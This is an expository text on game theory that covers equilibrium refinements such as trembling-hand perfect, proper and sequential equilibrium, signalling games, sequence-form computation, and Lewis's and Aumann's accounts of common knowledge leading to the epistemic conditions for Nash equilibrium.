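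Suppose that every player has a small chance of picking each action by mistake. Ann sometimes goes across, so Bob's plan matters and he should go down. Ann then expects almost 4 from going across and only about 3 from going down, so she switches to going across, and her original strategy is no longer part of an equilibrium.

A profile σ is *trembling-hand perfect* if it is the limit of a sequence of profiles that give every action positive probability, and the behaviour in σ at each information set is optimal against every profile in the sequence. Mistakes at different information sets are independent, even for the same player. Selten modelled this with the *agent normal form*, in which a separate agent with the player's payoffs acts at each information set. He proved that every finite game with perfect recall has a perfect equilibrium.

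*Taming selten's horse with impulse response* (Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten, 2025) lists the equilibria of Selten's horse. In the perfect ones, Ann and Bob go across, and Carol would pick right with probability at most ¼, since otherwise Bob would do better by going down. Carol therefore moves only if Ann or Bob goes down by mistake. If she thinks the mistake was Ann's with probability α, her expected payoff is 2α from right and 1 - α from left. She is willing to randomise only if these are equal, at α = ⅓, so Bob's mistake must be twice as likely as Ann's.

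The rejected equilibrium is better for all three players. In laboratory sessions of 50 rounds with changing partners, its outcome occurred in about 37% of plays and the perfect equilibrium's outcome in 17%. A refinement may therefore predict play poorly even when its reasoning looks sound.

Every perfect equilibrium is sequential, and every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect. Hillas and Kohlberg report that the perfect and sequential strategy profiles coincide except for special combinations of payoffs. For example, suppose Ann and Bob each say yes or no at the same time, and get 1 each if both say yes and 0 otherwise. Both saying no is a sequential equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching alone. It isn't perfect, because the slightest chance that the other says yes makes yes strictly better.

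Players may also fear their own mistakes. In an example by Jean-François Mertens, two people vote on which of them should make a decision with one right answer. If they vote for the same person, that person decides. If both vote for themselves, a coin toss picks who decides, and if each votes for the other, the right choice is made automatically. In the only equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies, both vote for themselves and would choose correctly. Yet in every perfect equilibrium of the game tree, at least one person votes for the other, because someone who is at least as likely to slip as the other person would rather let them decide. *Quasi-perfect equilibrium*, which Eric van Damme defined in 1984, removes this effect by having players allow for other people's future mistakes but not their own.

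Roger Myerson's *proper equilibrium*, from 1978, adds the requirement that worse mistakes be much rarer. In the approximating profiles, if one of a player's strategies gives a lower payoff than another, the player must choose the worse one with at most ε times the probability of the better one, where ε goes to zero. In the second entry game, importing is always worse for the entrant than building, so an entrant who enters by mistake has almost certainly built. The incumbent therefore shares, so (Out, Fight) is not proper.

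### Turning uncertainty about payoffs into a hidden move

Players often don't know each other's payoffs. In 1967 and 1968, Harsanyi showed how to treat this uncertainty as a hidden chance move. The move comes first and assigns each player a *type*, which determines the player's payoffs and private information. Players see only their own types, but the probabilities of the types are common knowledge. The result is an ordinary game tree with information sets.

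For example, suppose the incumbent in the original entry game is "tough" with probability 0.4 and "weak" otherwise. A price war gives the tough type 1.5 and the weak type -1, while sharing gives either type 1. The tough type therefore fights and the weak type shares, so the entrant expects 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2 from entering, and it enters.

The previous example was easy to solve because the entrant's belief came straight from the chance move. Now suppose the incumbent first sets a high or low price, which the entrant sees. A low price costs the weak type ½ and the tough type nothing. If only the tough type set a low price, the entrant would stay out whenever it saw one, so the weak type would set one too. If both types always set a low price, the entrant would learn nothing from it and would enter, so the weak type would lose ½ for no benefit.

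In one equilibrium, the tough type always sets a low price and the weak type does so with probability *r*. After a low price, the probability that the incumbent is tough is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6*r*).

The entrant is indifferent when this is ½, so *r* = ⅔. After a low price, it enters half the time, so the weak type gets ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 - ½ = 1. The weak type also gets 1 from a high price, which reveals its type and leads to entry. The tough type gets 1.75 from a low price and 1.5 from a high one. Both prices occur with positive probability, so Bayes' rule determines every belief.

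There is also a sequential equilibrium in which both types always set a high price and the entrant always goes in. It would go in after a low price too, because it would think the incumbent at least as likely to be weak as tough. Consistency allows this belief, although a low price costs only the weak type anything. (Forward induction, which treats unexpected moves as deliberate, would question it.)

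### Choosing a concept

The two entry games give a rough idea of how demanding the concepts are. The table shows whether each one accepts (Out, Fight).

| Concept | First game, single step | Second game, single step | Second game, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgame perfect | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weak perfect Bayesian | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sequential or trembling-hand perfect | No | Yes | No |
| Proper | No | No | No |

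Subgame perfection is enough if players see all earlier moves, or if the only hidden moves are simultaneous ones that everyone sees before the next stage. For games with hidden types and a few stages, perfect Bayesian equilibrium is usually the easiest to work out by hand, but the analysis should state which version it uses. The weak version is risky if parts of the tree that equilibrium play does not reach contain several decisions.

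Sequential equilibrium is the safer choice in that case, and Bonanno describes it as the most widely used concept for extensive-form games in economics and applied game theory. However, its consistency can be hard to check. Trembling-hand perfection is useful when ties in the payoffs matter, but quasi-perfection is better for excluding weakly dominated strategies. Proper equilibrium makes sense if people are much less likely to make mistakes that greatly reduce their payoffs, which is an assumption about behaviour that the game tree alone can't support.

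### The sequence form and linear programming

In two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, the sequence form can be used to find a Nash equilibrium without building the table of strategies. Hou, Cao and Dang (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, trace the sequence form to work by Romanovskii (1962), Koller and Megiddo (1992), and von Stengel (1996).

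The unknowns are weights on sequences of a player's own actions. The weight *x*(*s*) is the product of the probabilities with which the player chooses the actions in *s*. The empty sequence has weight 1, and at each information set that the player reaches by the sequence *s*,

Σ *x*(*sa*) = *x*(*s*),

where the sum runs over the available actions *a*. If *y* contains the opponent's weights, the expected payoff is *x*ᵀ*Ay*, where the matrix *A* holds the payoffs at the endings multiplied by any chance probabilities. This is linear in each player's weights, but it would contain products of unknowns if we used the probabilities at each information set.

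The player looks for the weights with the best worst case. For a fixed *x*, the opponent's best reply is the solution to a linear program, and duality turns that minimisation into a maximisation, so the whole problem becomes one linear program. Take the earlier game in which Ann hides a coin and Bob wins 3 if he finds it on the left and 1 if he finds it on the right. Bob chooses *x*_L, *x*_R and *v* to

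maximise *v* subject to *v* ≤ 3*x*_L, *v* ≤ *x*_R, *x*_L + *x*_R = 1 and *x*_L, *x*_R ≥ 0.

The solution is *x*_L = ¼ and *v* = ¾, so he opens the left box a quarter of the time, as before. Algorithms can solve such programs in time polynomial in the size of the tree. If the game isn't zero-sum, finding an equilibrium requires solving a harder *linear complementarity problem* for two players, or nonlinear equations for three or more.

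To recover the probability of action *a* after the sequence *s*, we divide *x*(*sa*) by *x*(*s*). If the player never plays *s*, this is 0/0, so the linear program does not determine what the player would do there. Algorithms for equilibrium refinements therefore force every weight to be positive, calculate the ratios, and then let the smallest weights go to zero.

This can matter even though all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value. In a game by Peter Bro Miltersen and Troels Bjerre Sørensen, Ann hides a coin heads or tails up and pays Bob $1 if he guesses correctly. She can also give him a gift of $1, which he sees before guessing. Giving it is a mistake, but in a quasi-perfect equilibrium Bob can guess heads every time after a gift. If Ann makes that mistake and has hidden tails, he gets only $1, although guessing at random would give him $1.50 on average. In the only proper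 equilibrium, he guesses at random.

### What the 2026 algorithms can compute

For almost two decades, researchers did not know how hard it is to find proper equilibria of game trees. The usual method ranks all of a player's complete strategies by payoff, and there may be exponentially many of them. In *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) found that ranking sequences of moves is enough. They score each sequence by the best payoff of any strategy that plays it, and require a lower-scoring sequence to have at most ε times the weight of a higher-scoring one. As ε goes to zero, this gives exactly the *normal-form proper equilibria*, which are defined by ranking complete strategies.

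Finding one is therefore no harder, up to polynomial factors, than finding a Nash equilibrium. The problem is PPAD-complete for two players, and for three or more it is complete for FIXPₐ, a class of problems about approximating fixed points. No fast algorithm is known for either problem in general games. The result depends on the tree structure. In *polytope games*, where linear constraints describe the possible strategies but there need not be a tree, finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard even with two players. Hou and colleagues independently found an equivalent description using sequences and developed numerical methods for games with any number of players.

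A fast algorithm for finding normal-form proper equilibria in two-player zero-sum game trees has existed since 2008. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives one for extensive-form proper equilibria, which are defined by comparing single actions while holding the rest of the player's own behaviour fixed, including mistakes. ChatGPT contributed substantially to the theorem and its proof.

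One of Ganzfried's examples shows that the two concepts differ. Ann can stop and get a payoff of 1, or continue and then choose between 1 and 0. A plan to continue and choose 1 is as good as stopping, so it is normal-form proper. The other definition allows for a mistake at her second move, so continuing is worth slightly less than 1 and she has to stop. Ganzfried's algorithm finds exact probabilities at every information set, but it requires perfect recall, and the payoffs and chance probabilities must be rational numbers. The theorem covers only zero-sum games, and the algorithm has no efficient implementation yet.

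Konicki and colleagues developed an algorithm for finding perfect Bayesian equilibria, as Bonanno defines them. It adapts *counterfactual regret minimisation*, which plays through a game many times and moves probability towards actions that would have done better. Their version weights the comparisons between actions by the player's beliefs. After each round, it updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule on the path of play, and off the path it spreads them evenly over the most plausible nodes.

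They proved that this converges in two-player zero-sum games. For other two-player games, the evidence is experimental. On about 2,000 games with payoffs of around 10, the most a player could gain by changing one decision averaged about 0.01 after 500 rounds and slightly less after 5,000. The algorithm was usually slower than the ordinary version, but less than ten times slower. They also tried it in the model-building method where they had earlier used generalised backward induction. It mostly beat unrefined Nash equilibrium in a card-like game with many hidden moves, but had no clear advantage in a bargaining game, where large parts of the simplified trees had almost no hidden information left.

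## What common knowledge means, according to Lewis and Aumann

The methods described so far find solutions from the game tree. Whether players would follow a solution also depends on what they know about the game and each other. The usual argument that they would follow it assumes that the game and everyone's rationality are common knowledge, which is a much stronger condition than every player knowing them.

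### The messy-faces puzzle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a puzzle like one J. E. Littlewood published in 1953. Some friends have been eating barbecued ribs, and several of them have sauce on their faces. Each can see everyone's face except their own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until all the messy diners have wiped their faces. The diners are perfect reasoners, and they don't speak. If *k* people are messy, nobody wipes their face during the first *k* - 1 rings, and all the messy diners do so at ring *k*.

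If only Cathy is messy, she sees only clean faces, so she wipes hers at the first ring. If Cathy and Jennifer are both messy, Cathy reasons that if her own face were clean, Jennifer would have wiped hers at the first ring. Jennifer didn't, so Cathy wipes her face at the second ring, and Jennifer does the same for the same reason. The general case follows by induction. Suppose that *j* messy diners always act at ring *j*. If there are *j* + 1, each of them sees *j* messy faces and waits to see whether those diners act at ring *j*. When they don't, each messy diner concludes that their own face must be messy too, and wipes it at the next ring.

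If two or more people are messy, everyone can see that someone is messy before the cook announces it. Yet without the announcement, nobody would ever work out that their own face was messy. Suppose again that only Cathy and Jennifer are messy. Before the announcement, Cathy thinks that her own face may be clean, in which case Jennifer would see only clean faces. So Cathy knows that someone is messy, but she doesn't know that Jennifer knows it. After the announcement, Cathy knows that Jennifer knows, and she needs to know this to conclude anything from Jennifer's inaction at the first ring.

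If Mark is messy too, everyone knows that everyone knows that someone is messy. But for all Cathy knows, Jennifer thinks Mark might see only clean faces. In general, when *k* faces are messy, the diners have *k* - 1 levels of this knowledge, but the argument needs *k*.

The announcement has to be public. If two or more people are messy and the cook secretly whispers the same sentence to each diner, the diners learn nothing about what the others know, and nobody ever wipes their face. Public inaction can also be informative. When nobody wipes their face at the first ring, everyone learns that at least two people are messy, and knows that the others learn it too.

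### Levels of knowledge

To make this precise, let Ω be a set of *states*, each of which is a full description of how things might be. An *event* is a set of states. For example, the event that Cathy is messy contains all the states in which she is messy. The *knowledge operator* Kᵢ turns an event E into another event, Kᵢ(E), which contains the states in which person *i* knows E. The standard axioms are:

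- Kᵢ(E) ⊆ E. People only know things that are true.
- Kᵢ(Ω) = Ω. They always know that the true state is somewhere in Ω.
- Kᵢ(E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ …) = Kᵢ(E₁) ∩ Kᵢ(E₂) ∩ … . They know several things together exactly when they know each of them.
- Kᵢ(E) ⊆ Kᵢ(Kᵢ(E)). If they know something, they know that they know it.
- If a state is not in Kᵢ(E), then in that state *i* knows that it is not. People know what they don't know.

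These are strong assumptions. The third implies that people know every logical consequence of what they know, and the last implies that they are aware of every possibility. Dropping the first axiom gives a theory of belief, since beliefs can be false.

An event is *mutual knowledge* if everyone knows it. Write K¹(E) for the intersection of Kᵢ(E) over all the people in the group. The higher levels are

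Kᵐ(E) = K¹(Kᵐ⁻¹(E)),

so K²(E) means that everyone knows that everyone knows E. *Common knowledge* is the intersection of all the levels:

CK(E) = K¹(E) ∩ K²(E) ∩ K³(E) ∩ …

Jon Barwise gave another definition, which avoids the infinite list. He defined CK(E) as the largest event C that satisfies C = K¹(E ∩ C). When C holds, everyone knows that both E and C hold. Under the axioms above, the two definitions give the same event.

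### How Lewis gets infinitely many levels from a few conditions

These definitions don't explain how people could come to have common knowledge. The philosopher David Lewis offered an explanation in his 1969 book *Convention*. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, goes through it in detail. For Lewis, it is common knowledge in a group that *x* if there is an actual state of affairs A such that:

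1. everyone has reason to believe that A holds,
2. A indicates to everyone that they all have reason to believe that A holds, and
3. A indicates *x* to everyone.

A *indicates* *x* to a person if having reason to believe A would thereby give that person reason to believe *x*. In the puzzle, A is the cook speaking aloud at the table, and *x* is that someone is messy. The diners hear the cook, they can see that the others hear too, and they take the cook to be truthful. Lewis calls A a *basis* for common knowledge.

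He also assumes that the members of the group have reason to believe that they share background information and standards of inductive reasoning, so that A indicates the same things to all of them. The levels then follow one after another:

- Cathy has reason to believe A, and A indicates *x* to her. She therefore has reason to believe *x*, and so does everyone else.
- A indicates to Cathy that Jennifer has reason to believe A. Cathy also has reason to believe that A indicates *x* to Jennifer, because they share standards. Putting these together, A indicates to Cathy that Jennifer has reason to believe *x*. Since Cathy has reason to believe A, she has reason to believe that Jennifer has reason to believe *x*.
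- A indicates this about Jennifer to Mark as well. We can therefore repeat the previous step with "Jennifer has reason to believe *x*" in place of *x*. Cathy then has reason to believe that Mark has reason to believe that Jennifer has reason to believe *x*.

Each round produces something new that A indicates to everyone, and the next round can start from it. Three conditions and an assumption about shared standards are therefore enough to generate every level.

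Lewis states the second step without deriving it from the definition of indication. Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, filled this gap by supposing that each person accepts some logic of reasoning, and that A indicates *x* to a person if that logic allows an inference from A to *x*. Vromen objects that people would then have reason to believe every logical truth and could never have reasons for two contradictory claims. But people often do have reasons for contradictory claims. For example, they had a reason to think Richard Nixon was a pacifist, because he was a Quaker, and a reason to think he wasn't, because he was a Republican. Vromen's own reconstruction treats reasons as objects that people can combine, so a reason to believe A and a reason to believe that A implies *x* together make a reason to believe *x*. This requires much less logic, although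 the combined reasons get more complicated at each level.

### Why Lewis speaks of reasons to believe

A person can have a reason to believe something without having thought about it. Lewis described the hierarchy as "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning". Forming a belief takes reasoning, and each further level requires more rationality and more confidence in the rationality of others. He expected people to form actual beliefs only at the first few levels.

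Reasons to believe can also be misleading. If the cook is joking and all the faces are clean, everyone still has reason to believe that someone is messy, and reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it. In 1978 Lewis called the name "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what people have in such a case need not be knowledge and may not even be true. "Common reason to believe" would have been more accurate. Common reason to believe becomes common belief if everyone believes whatever they have reason to believe, and the same basis A makes this public too.

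### What common knowledge does in Lewis's account of convention

Lewis needed the concept of common knowledge to explain what a convention is. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a bend in a country without traffic rules. Each can keep left or right. Each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they crash. Those two outcomes are the pure equilibria, and neither is better than the other.

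In *Les conventions sans la connaissance commune ?*, Egré and Roy (2012) compare Lewis's two definitions of a convention. In the first, a regularity in behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do. The second also requires these three facts to be common knowledge.

Lewis added the common knowledge requirement because people can coordinate on the basis of false beliefs about each other. Suppose both drivers keep right, but each does so only because she thinks the other is an automaton that always keeps right. Lewis doesn't count this as a convention. It also wouldn't be a convention if each driver knew the other was reasoning but thought the other took *her* for an automaton. One can construct a similar case at every level of beliefs about beliefs, and requiring common knowledge excludes them all.

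Common knowledge is hard to defend as a requirement for keeping a convention going. A driver who has always seen people keep right has a good reason to keep right, even with no view about what those people believe. Egré and Roy report that Brian Skyrms raised a similar doubt. Binmore (2008), in *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, adds that under Aumann's definition almost nothing can become common knowledge in a large society. But large societies clearly have conventions. Common knowledge can therefore explain why it is reasonable to follow a convention, but most conventions probably survive without it.

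### Aumann's partitions

Several people arrived at the idea of common knowledge around the same time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis in a 1967 report, two years before Lewis's book. Stephen Schiffer defined it in 1972 under the name "mutual knowledge*". The encyclopedia describes his work as independent, although Schiffer told Egré and Roy that he and Lewis had corresponded at the time and that each acknowledged the other's share in the idea.

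Game theorists mostly use the version that Aumann introduced in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). It represents a person's information by a *partition*, which divides the states into cells. The person can tell two states apart only if they are in different cells. In a given state, the person knows E if the cell containing that state lies entirely within E. Cells work like information sets in a game tree, except that they contain states instead of nodes. Knowledge defined this way satisfies all five axioms, and any operator that satisfies them comes from a partition.

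For example, suppose a card has a number from 1 to 5 on it. Ann learns only which of the sets {1,2}, {3,4} and {5} contains the number. Bob learns the exact number unless it is 2 or 3, which he can't tell apart, so his cells are {1}, {2,3}, {4} and {5}. Let E be the event that the number is at most 3. The table shows each level of mutual knowledge, with the last column of each row used as the event in the next row.

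| Event | Ann knows it at | Bob knows it at | Both know it at |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = {1,2,3} | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| K¹(E) = {1,2} | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| K²(E) = {1} | no state | 1 | no state |

Suppose that the number is 1. Ann and Bob both know that it is at most 3, and both know that they both know it. But the third level fails, because Ann doesn't know that Bob knows that Ann knows it. Ann thinks that the number might be 2. If it were 2, Bob would think that it might be 3, and if it were 3, Ann would think that it might be 4.

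This chain is an example of Aumann's *reachability* test. A state is reachable if one can get to it from the true state by a series of steps, each between two states that someone can't tell apart. An event is common knowledge if it contains every reachable state. Starting from 1, Ann can't tell 1 from 2, Bob can't tell 2 from 3, and Ann can't tell 3 from 4. The chain stops at 4, because Bob can identify 4 and Ann can only confuse it with 3. The reachable states are therefore 1, 2, 3 and 4. E is not common knowledge, because it leaves out 4, but it is common knowledge that the number isn't 5.

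The sets of mutually reachable states also form a partition, called the *meet*. It is the finest partition in which every cell is both a union of Ann's cells and a union of Bob's. Here its cells are {1,2,3,4} and {5}. Aumann formally defines E as common knowledge in a state if E contains the cell of the meet that includes that state. We can therefore test for common knowledge by checking a single set instead of infinitely many levels of knowledge.

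The test also lets us picture the messy-faces puzzle as a cube. With three diners there are eight states, one at each corner, and each edge joins two states that differ in one person's face. Before the announcement, no diner can tell apart two states that differ only in their own face. Every corner is therefore reachable from every other along the edges, so nothing informative about the faces is common knowledge. The announcement removes the corner where all the faces are clean. If nobody moves at the first ring, the three corners with one messy face are removed too. If nobody moves at the second, only the corner with three messy faces is left.

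### People who cannot agree to disagree

Aumann used this definition to prove a theorem. Suppose Ann and Bob start with the same probabilities for all the states, called a *common prior*. Each then receives private information and updates by Bayes' rule. If their new probabilities for an event E are common knowledge, these probabilities must be equal, even if Ann and Bob have learned different things.

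The proof is short. Let *p* be the common prior, and let *q*_A and *q*_B be Ann's and Bob's new probabilities for E. Let P be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. Since Ann's probability is common knowledge, it is *q*_A in every state in P. P is made up of separate cells P₁, P₂, … of her partition, and in each of them

*p*(E ∩ Pⱼ) = *q*_A *p*(Pⱼ).

Adding these equations gives *p*(E ∩ P) = *q*_A *p*(P). The same argument with Bob's cells gives *p*(E ∩ P) = *q*_B *p*(P). Since *p*(P) is positive, *q*_A = *q*_B.

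Ann and Bob can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, if those probabilities aren't common knowledge. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Ann's cells are {*a*,*b*} and {*c*,*d*}, Bob's are {*a*,*b*,*c*} and {*d*}, and the event E is {*a*,*d*}. If the true state is *a*, Ann gives E a probability of ½ and Bob gives it ⅓. Ann knows Bob's probability, since it is ⅓ in both of the states she considers possible. Bob knows Ann's, since it is ½ in every state. But Bob thinks the state may be *c*. In that case Ann couldn't rule out *d*, where Bob would be certain of E. So Bob doesn't know that Ann knows his probability.

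The disagreement disappears if they take turns saying their probabilities aloud. Ann says ½, and Bob learns nothing because she would say that in any state. Bob says ⅓, which rules out *d*. If the state were *c*, Ann would now know it and her probability would drop to 0. Instead she says ½ again, so Bob learns that the state is *a* or *b* and changes his answer to ½. As with the bell, he learns this because Ann didn't change her answer when she might have. Aumann noted that such exchanges continue until the probabilities are equal.

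In real life people often disagree openly, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must often fail. People may not trust each other to process information correctly. Aumann suggested they may suspect each other of systematic biases, such as ignoring unpleasant evidence. Or they may not have a common prior. Harsanyi argued that rational people who have had exactly the same information should have the same probabilities, but this is close to restating the assumption. The common prior matters for games because Harsanyi's method of treating hidden payoffs as a chance move normally gives all players the same probabilities for that move. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey used similar reasoning in 1982 to show that purely speculative trade is impossible between players with a common prior. If it is common knowledge that both sides want to bet against each other, each should wonder what the other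 knows.

### Where the two accounts differ

The two accounts are similar in some ways. In Aumann's model, the counterpart to Lewis's basis is an event that can't occur without everyone knowing it, such as a cook's announcement to the whole table. Every cell of the meet is an event of this kind, and anything that is common knowledge follows from one. When Lewis's conditions are written with knowledge operators, they imply the whole hierarchy.

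Cubitt and Sugden argued that this translation loses what is distinctive about Lewis's theory. Aumann's partitions describe what people know in each state, but not how they came to know it. In Lewis's account, people start from something they can observe and draw conclusions by steps that we can examine. In *Common reasoning in games*, Cubitt and Sugden (2014) make the same criticism of Aumann's later work on rationality. His model describes a situation in which everyone's rationality is common knowledge, but leaves out the reasoning by which players might find out which strategies are rational. This omission matters if game theorists want to claim that players could work out a solution for themselves. However, Aumann's version is much easier to use for checking whether a given situation includes common knowledge.

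The two accounts can also give different answers. *Uncommon Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017) describes a game show in which two contestants, Roman and Columba, can see each other and a toy sailboat. They each win $1,000 if both press a button and the boat's mast is taller than 100 cm. Anyone who presses alone, or when the mast is too short, loses $100. The mast is 300 cm tall, so it seems completely public that it is taller than 100 cm.

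But people judge heights with small errors. Suppose that however tall the mast looks to one contestant, for all that contestant knows it looks 10 cm shorter to the other. It looks 300 cm tall to Roman, so for all he knows it looks 290 cm tall to Columba. If it did, then for all she knew it would look 280 cm tall to him. After 21 such steps the apparent height is 90 cm, so by the reachability test it isn't common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

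Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, argue that Lewis's version survives. Roman can't rule out that the mast is 290 cm tall, but this doesn't give him a reason to believe that it is. His evidence supports 300 cm, and he has reason to believe that Columba's does too. The chain of possibilities therefore gives neither contestant a reason to believe that the mast is shorter, and they have reason to believe at every level that it is taller than 100 cm. Lewis's version fits the ordinary idea of a public fact better than the strict definition does, but it does so by requiring less, since someone can have a reason to believe something and still have some doubt about it.

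### Whether finite minds can have common knowledge

Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, answers the common objection that nobody can hold infinitely many thoughts by pointing out that people easily believe infinitely many things. For example, he believes, for every positive whole number *n*, that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus exactly *n* times. He doesn't need a separate thought for each number, because all these beliefs follow from one that is easy to hold. Common knowledge could work the same way, with a person grasping that an event is public and working out particular levels only when needed.

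Experiments suggest that people do something like this. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, had people read stories, such as one about two neighbours and a car crash. In some versions the neighbours saw the crash together, and in others one learned privately that the other had seen it. Readers then rated how sure they were that the characters held various beliefs about each other's beliefs.

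When the event was public, readers were on average 88% confident that a character knew about it. Their confidence was 76% for beliefs with two levels of embedding and 73% for beliefs with six. De Freitas and colleagues also asked whether it would be justified to attribute beliefs with any number of levels. About 63% of answers were yes for public events, compared with 23% when only one character knew about the other. The readers made mistakes in both directions, and they were judging fictional characters, not making decisions of their own. But the results fit the idea that people infer deep levels from the fact that an event is public instead of working them out one by one.

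Finite minds can therefore have common reason to believe, and probably common belief too, if belief includes what people would readily infer. Strict common knowledge is harder to get, but not because it is infinite. It fails if any chain of doubts, however long and far-fetched, leads to a state where the event is false. The sailboat contestants are ideal reasoners, and they still fail the test because their eyesight is imperfect. (A weaker notion, approximate common knowledge, allows for a little doubt at each level.)

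### What game theorists take to be common knowledge

Three things are usually on the list.

| Assumption | What it means in the entry game |
|---|---|
| The rules, including who moves when, what they can do and what they see | The entrant moves first, and the incumbent sees whether it has entered |
| The payoffs | After an entry, the incumbent gets 1 from sharing and -1 from fighting |
| Rationality | Each firm maximises its own expected payoff, given its beliefs |

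In games with chance moves, the rules include the probabilities of those moves. The rules don't include the players' strategies, because each player has to work out what the others will do.

Cubitt and Sugden note that most applications of game theory assume common knowledge of rationality without saying so. A theorist can easily do this without noticing, because anything true in every state of Aumann's framework is automatically common knowledge. If every player in a model is rational in every state, their rationality is therefore common knowledge. The partitions are common knowledge too. Aumann argued that this doesn't make the framework less general, because a full description of a state already includes what each person learns in it.

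Lewis's account suggests asking what public basis each item on the list could have. This is often easy to answer for the rules, since someone can read them aloud to all the players together. Payoffs are harder, because announcing a cash prize doesn't reveal how much a player cares about fairness. Harsanyi's method doesn't remove this difficulty, since the probabilities of the possible payoffs then need a public basis instead. Rationality is the hardest, because no announcement could show everyone that all the players are rational.

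Small games need much less than the full list. In the entry game, the entrant has to know the incumbent's payoffs and that the incumbent is rational and will see the entry. The incumbent doesn't need to know the entrant's payoffs or whether the entrant is rational, because it only responds to what it sees. Longer games generally need more levels, just as more messy faces do. Assuming common knowledge covers games of every length.

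## What players must know to reach a Nash equilibrium

In a one-shot game, where everyone chooses once without seeing the others' choices, common knowledge of only the rules, the payoffs and the players' rationality often isn't enough to produce a Nash equilibrium. The players also need to know something about how they expect each other to play. If two players know this, they don't need common knowledge at all.

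### What common knowledge of rationality rules out

A strategy is *strictly dominated* if another of the player's strategies, possibly a mixed one, gives a higher expected payoff whatever the others do. No belief about the others makes such a strategy best, so a rational player never uses it. The converse also holds, since every strategy that isn't strictly dominated is a best response to some belief. (With three or more players, this may have to be a belief that the others' choices are correlated.)

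The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic game theory gives this example, in which Ann picks the row.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Bob always gets more from Left than from Right, so if he is rational he won't play Right. Top gives Ann more than Bottom unless Bob plays Right, so if she knows that he is rational she won't play Bottom. No more strategies can be removed, because each remaining one is a best response to one of the other player's remaining strategies. In general, each further round of removal requires one more level of knowledge about rationality, and common knowledge covers any number of rounds.

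Bernheim and Pearce independently introduced this approach in 1984 and called the strategies that players can justify in this way *rationalizable*. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) and Tan and Werlang (1988) proved that if players are rational and there is common belief in their rationality, they choose strategies that survive the repeated removal of strictly dominated ones. Every combination of surviving strategies is consistent with these assumptions, so they don't narrow the prediction further.

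Removing dominated strategies leaves only defection in the prisoner's dilemma. But in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve (be cautious) or drive on (be bold), neither strategy is dominated, so both remain.

| | Bob is cautious | Bob is bold |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is cautious | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Ann is bold | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Let *p* be the probability Ann assigns to Bob being cautious. Her expected payoff is 3*p* + 2(1 - *p*) = 2 + *p* if she is cautious and 4*p* if she is bold, so she should be bold if *p* is above ⅔ and cautious if it is below. Neither action is dominated, and all four combinations of actions, including the crash, are consistent with common knowledge of rationality.

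Rational players could crash in the following way. Suppose Ann is bold because she expects Bob to be cautious. She can still consider him rational, because she may think he expects her to be bold. She can also think that he considers her rational, because he may think she expects him to be cautious, and so on. Bob reasons in the same way with the roles reversed. Neither doubts anyone's rationality at any level, but each is wrong about what the other expects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common knowledge points out that they would want to change their plans if they found out.

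The tables for the entry game and the centipede game contain no strictly dominated strategies either. Judged by the tables alone, common knowledge of rationality allows the entrant to go in and start a price war, and it allows Ann and Bob to pass at every move. (Requiring rationality at each node of the tree may rule out more.)

In finite games, the order in which we delete strictly dominated strategies doesn't affect which ones survive. *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games* (Crescenzi, 2026) discusses a simple infinite game where it does. A single player names a number strictly between 0 and 1 and gets that number as a payoff. Every number is dominated by a larger one, so deleting all dominated numbers at once leaves none. But if we first delete all numbers above ½, and then all numbers below it, ½ survives because we have already deleted everything better.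 We can avoid this by letting deleted strategies still rule out the strategies they dominate.

### Two players who know each other's conjectures

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked how little players need to know to be in equilibrium. They start with an easy case in which every player is rational and knows their own payoffs and what the others will do. Each player then chooses a best response to the others' actual choices, which is a Nash equilibrium by definition.

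The players don't even have to believe that the others are rational. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. Both choose B, and each is certain that the other will. Yet the first player thinks there is a 50% chance that the second player is irrationally choosing B despite holding beliefs that make A the better choice.

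Usually players are unsure what the others will do. Aumann and Brandenburger call a player's probabilities for the others' actions a *conjecture*. Their theorem for two players says that the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if three things are mutual knowledge: the payoffs, both players' rationality, and the conjectures themselves. (To "know" something here means to give it probability 1.)

The proof starts with any action that Bob thinks Ann might choose. Bob knows that Ann is rational, and he knows her payoffs and her conjecture about him, so the action must be a best response to that conjecture. Likewise, every action that Ann thinks Bob might choose is a best response to his conjecture about her. If we read each conjecture as a mixed strategy of the player it is about, each strategy uses only best responses to the other, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

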